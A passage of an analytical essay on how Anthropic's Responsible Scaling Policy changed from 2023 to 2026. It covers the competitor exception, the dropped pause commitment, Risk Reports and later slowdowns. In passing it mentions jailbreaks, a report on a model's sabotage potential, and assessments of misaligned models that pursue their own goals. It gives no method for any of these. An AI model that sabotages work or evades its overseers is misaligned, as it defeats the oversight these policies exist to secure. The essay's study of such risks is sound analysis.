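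Comparing the states with each other doesn't help show whether RSPs helped or hindered regulation, because all three legislated after RSPs had appeared. The three laws also aren't independent. New York aligned its law with California's, and Illinois used nearly identical definitions and requirements, so a single compromise in California may explain most of the outcome.

The drafting history counts weakly against Campos's expectation that policymakers would mistake RSPs for adequate risk management. Two legislatures passed stricter bills after RSPs existed, which suggests that most of their members did not think company policies were enough. The governors stopped or softened those bills, but Hochul's stated objection was to vague obligations, not that companies already had the risk under control. This evidence is weak because politicians don't always give all their reasons, and a familiar,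 milder alternative may have made it easier to reject a strict bill.

Policy windows have recurred so far, as Hubinger expected. California passed SB 53 the year after the veto, and Illinois added its audit requirement less than a year after that. Starting in 2028, the office that administers New York's law must also recommend any updates to it in a yearly report.

Campos's concern about time is harder to dismiss. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross the company's higher capability thresholds within two years. Illinois will not require companies to hire an auditor until January 2028, near the end of that period and more than four years after Anthropic published its first RSP.

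## Did the commitments hold and improve?

A law binds every company at once, but a company that pauses under its own policy may be overtaken. ARC Evals suggested the competitor exception for this reason. Campos called it the "white knight clause" and made it the target of his third objection. He argued that every company believes it is the careful one, so a clause that lets the careful company carry on can excuse all of them.

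### The competitor exception

METR, then still called ARC Evals, worried that RSPs might slow cautious developers while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could, which might increase the overall risk. It therefore proposed a clause letting a developer continue scaling in some scenarios, under strict conditions. The developer would have to believe that other companies' scaling posed an unacceptably high risk, and to have tried every other way of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself.

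These conditions make the clause embarrassing to use, but the developer itself judges whether it has met them. Suppose three companies are about equally advanced and each thinks the other two are careless. Each can conclude in good faith that stopping would only give the lead to a less careful company, and all three continue.

Campos acknowledged that Anthropic's 2023 policy had a weaker version of the exception. Williams and Freund report that it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. Anthropic broadened the clause in version 2 so that it could lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation. The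 rival no longer had to be a bad actor, so the clause moved closer to the one Campos objected to.

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic reversed the starting point. Previously it had promised strong future protections and kept the right to lower them if competitors did less. Now it promises weaker ones and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The details are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and they concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model as needed in two situations:

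- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

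Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell how careful its competitors are. Yet it considers a race with careless competitors likely enough to prepare for. If two close rivals adopted these rules and both had strong protections, each would have to keep up with the other's protections. But neither would have to delay if both lacked strong protections, so the rules would not get them out of the situation that worried Campos.

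Some of ARC Evals' conditions survive in a milder form. If Anthropic finds that AI developers are imposing high risk, and goes ahead partly because competitors would do so anyway, it must publish what it knows about those competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve it.

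### Nine versions in three years

Campos also predicted that companies would not strengthen their first versions in time. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and version 3.4 appears to be in force in December 2026.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces several numerical rules with general ones; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
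| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold above ASL-3; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the implied commitment to pause; adds Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; confirms that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances |
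| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; shows fully unredacted Risk Reports to fewer staff; requires disclosure of redactions |

In a later comment, Campos called version 2 worse and less specific than version 1, though he credited RSPs with starting a useful debate. It was certainly less specific. In version 2, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold safety margin with informal estimates of how quickly capabilities would improve. Version 1 required ASL-3 protections for a model that could carry out certain autonomy tasks, but version 2 required only further testing of such a model. Anthropic explained that the three-month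 interval had led to rushed tests, that nobody could yet calculate a reliable margin, and that autonomy at that level did not need ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic had also had trouble keeping to the first version, and in October 2024 it listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had changed its autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for the three-day delay, but it dealt with two of the four by relaxing the rule.

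It is less clear whether version 2 was worse overall. Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed set of tests and required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because predefined tests may miss emerging risks, a concern close to Campos's second objection. The change made the policy more thorough in principle but harder for outsiders to check, because it is easier to tell whether a company has met a numerical criterion than whether it has made a good argument.

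His prediction was more accurate for ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic left the hardest part of its policy, defining ASL-4, for later, but promised to do it before first training an ASL-3 model. It dropped the general form of this promise in March 2025, arguing that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, and activated its ASL-3 protections two months later. By then it had described some capabilities that would require more than ASL-3, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 protections.

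Something similar happened with AI research. Under version 2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the requirement.

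The threshold that remains is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute. If this normally grows threefold through more hardware and threefold through better algorithms, it grows

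3 × 3 = 9 times per year,

and at double the rate of progress it would grow

9 × 9 = 81 times per year.

In version 3.4 Anthropic added that the overall rate has to rise. Suppose that growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but that AI's help kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, but the model still would not meet the definition. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating, and it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The promises about competitors and the only automatic requirement for outside review depend on this definition.

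### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic retreated from this commitment in 2026 and gave three reasons. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity" about the risks, which Karnofsky called the "grey zone". The political climate had turned against regulation. And the company might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

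Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, went further and argued that a substantial pause by one company had never been a core goal. When he helped develop RSPs in 2023, he wanted them to make companies prepare protections urgently, to test practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would probably make the company look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He also wanted to remove the pressure the old triggers had put on staff to judge models less capable.

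Karnofsky argued that the RSP had nonetheless changed what Anthropic did. Its researchers developed classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the RSP required resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Deploying the classifiers required many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to run them cheaply, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who offered the models on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Karnofsky thought that without the RSP only some teams would have prioritized this work, leaving the models poorly protected.

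Karnofsky thought the RSP's effect on security was mixed. The RSP led to more security work, including limits on how quickly data can leave the company's network, which make it harder to steal a large model. But he worried that this work had drawn attention away from many small, routine improvements. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop a technically skilled employee from stealing a model. Karnofsky thought that requirement was unrealistic in the time available.

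Karnofsky has a large personal stake in the policy, but his account is detailed and includes failures. It also gives some support to the old approach, because the protections that improved most were ones Anthropic had to have before it could release a model. He attributed most of the effect of these requirements to everyone in the company knowing that leadership had publicly set the goal. He expected embarrassment to remain a strong incentive without the threat of a pause, but acknowledged that this was an open question.

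Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the account of what Anthropic had promised. He wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Many of these conversations arose because he thought Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Employees denied that this promise existed and told him to hold the company to the RSP, which they described as its explicit commitment. He considered version 3.0 a meaningful breach of that commitment.

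Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding commitment. But he had not encountered such assurances himself, and was surprised at how few specific examples critics gave of who had promised what. The written record partly supports both Karnofsky and the critics. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, which included the competitor exception from the start. But version 2.2 had a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models near the top, while the exception was in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund.

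Hubinger said in the same discussion that his case for RSPs had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. He said version 3.0 relies on transparency instead.

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the new version but became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open.

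### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic commits to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes to such a weapon. It recommends that the industry have protections good enough to stop even well-funded teams from reliably misusing or stealing the model. Readers can therefore see how far Anthropic's own commitment falls short of what it believes safety would require.

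Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for improving the company's protections. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It has met some of them. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic completed this in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

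Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, are the larger change. They cover all its publicly available models and some it uses only internally. For each kind of threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its protections and explain whether the benefits justify it. This comes closer to ordinary risk management than the 2023 policy did, because Anthropic must now assess the harm itself as well as the model's capabilities. But it still sets no limit in advance. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the analysis of misaligned models (those with harmful goals of their own) rests on eight claims, many worded as "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "low".

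Outsiders have only a limited right to check these judgements. Anthropic must get an external review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to assess the risk, or if the Trust asks for one. It has been running trial reviews and says it wants to make them regular. In a separate annual review, a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

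### Slowing down without a commitment

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that signatories of a public statement, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its pause commitment among their reasons. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

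Less than two weeks after the statement, Anthropic did slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted it to go more slowly. He described the company's measures as first steps that it hoped to formalise over time.

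These steps count against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back without a commitment to pause. But the company decides for itself when to slow down and for how long. A pause under the old policy would at least have had published conditions for ending it.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considered the voluntary period far too short. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Anthropic's waiting periods would then add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under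 the proposed law.
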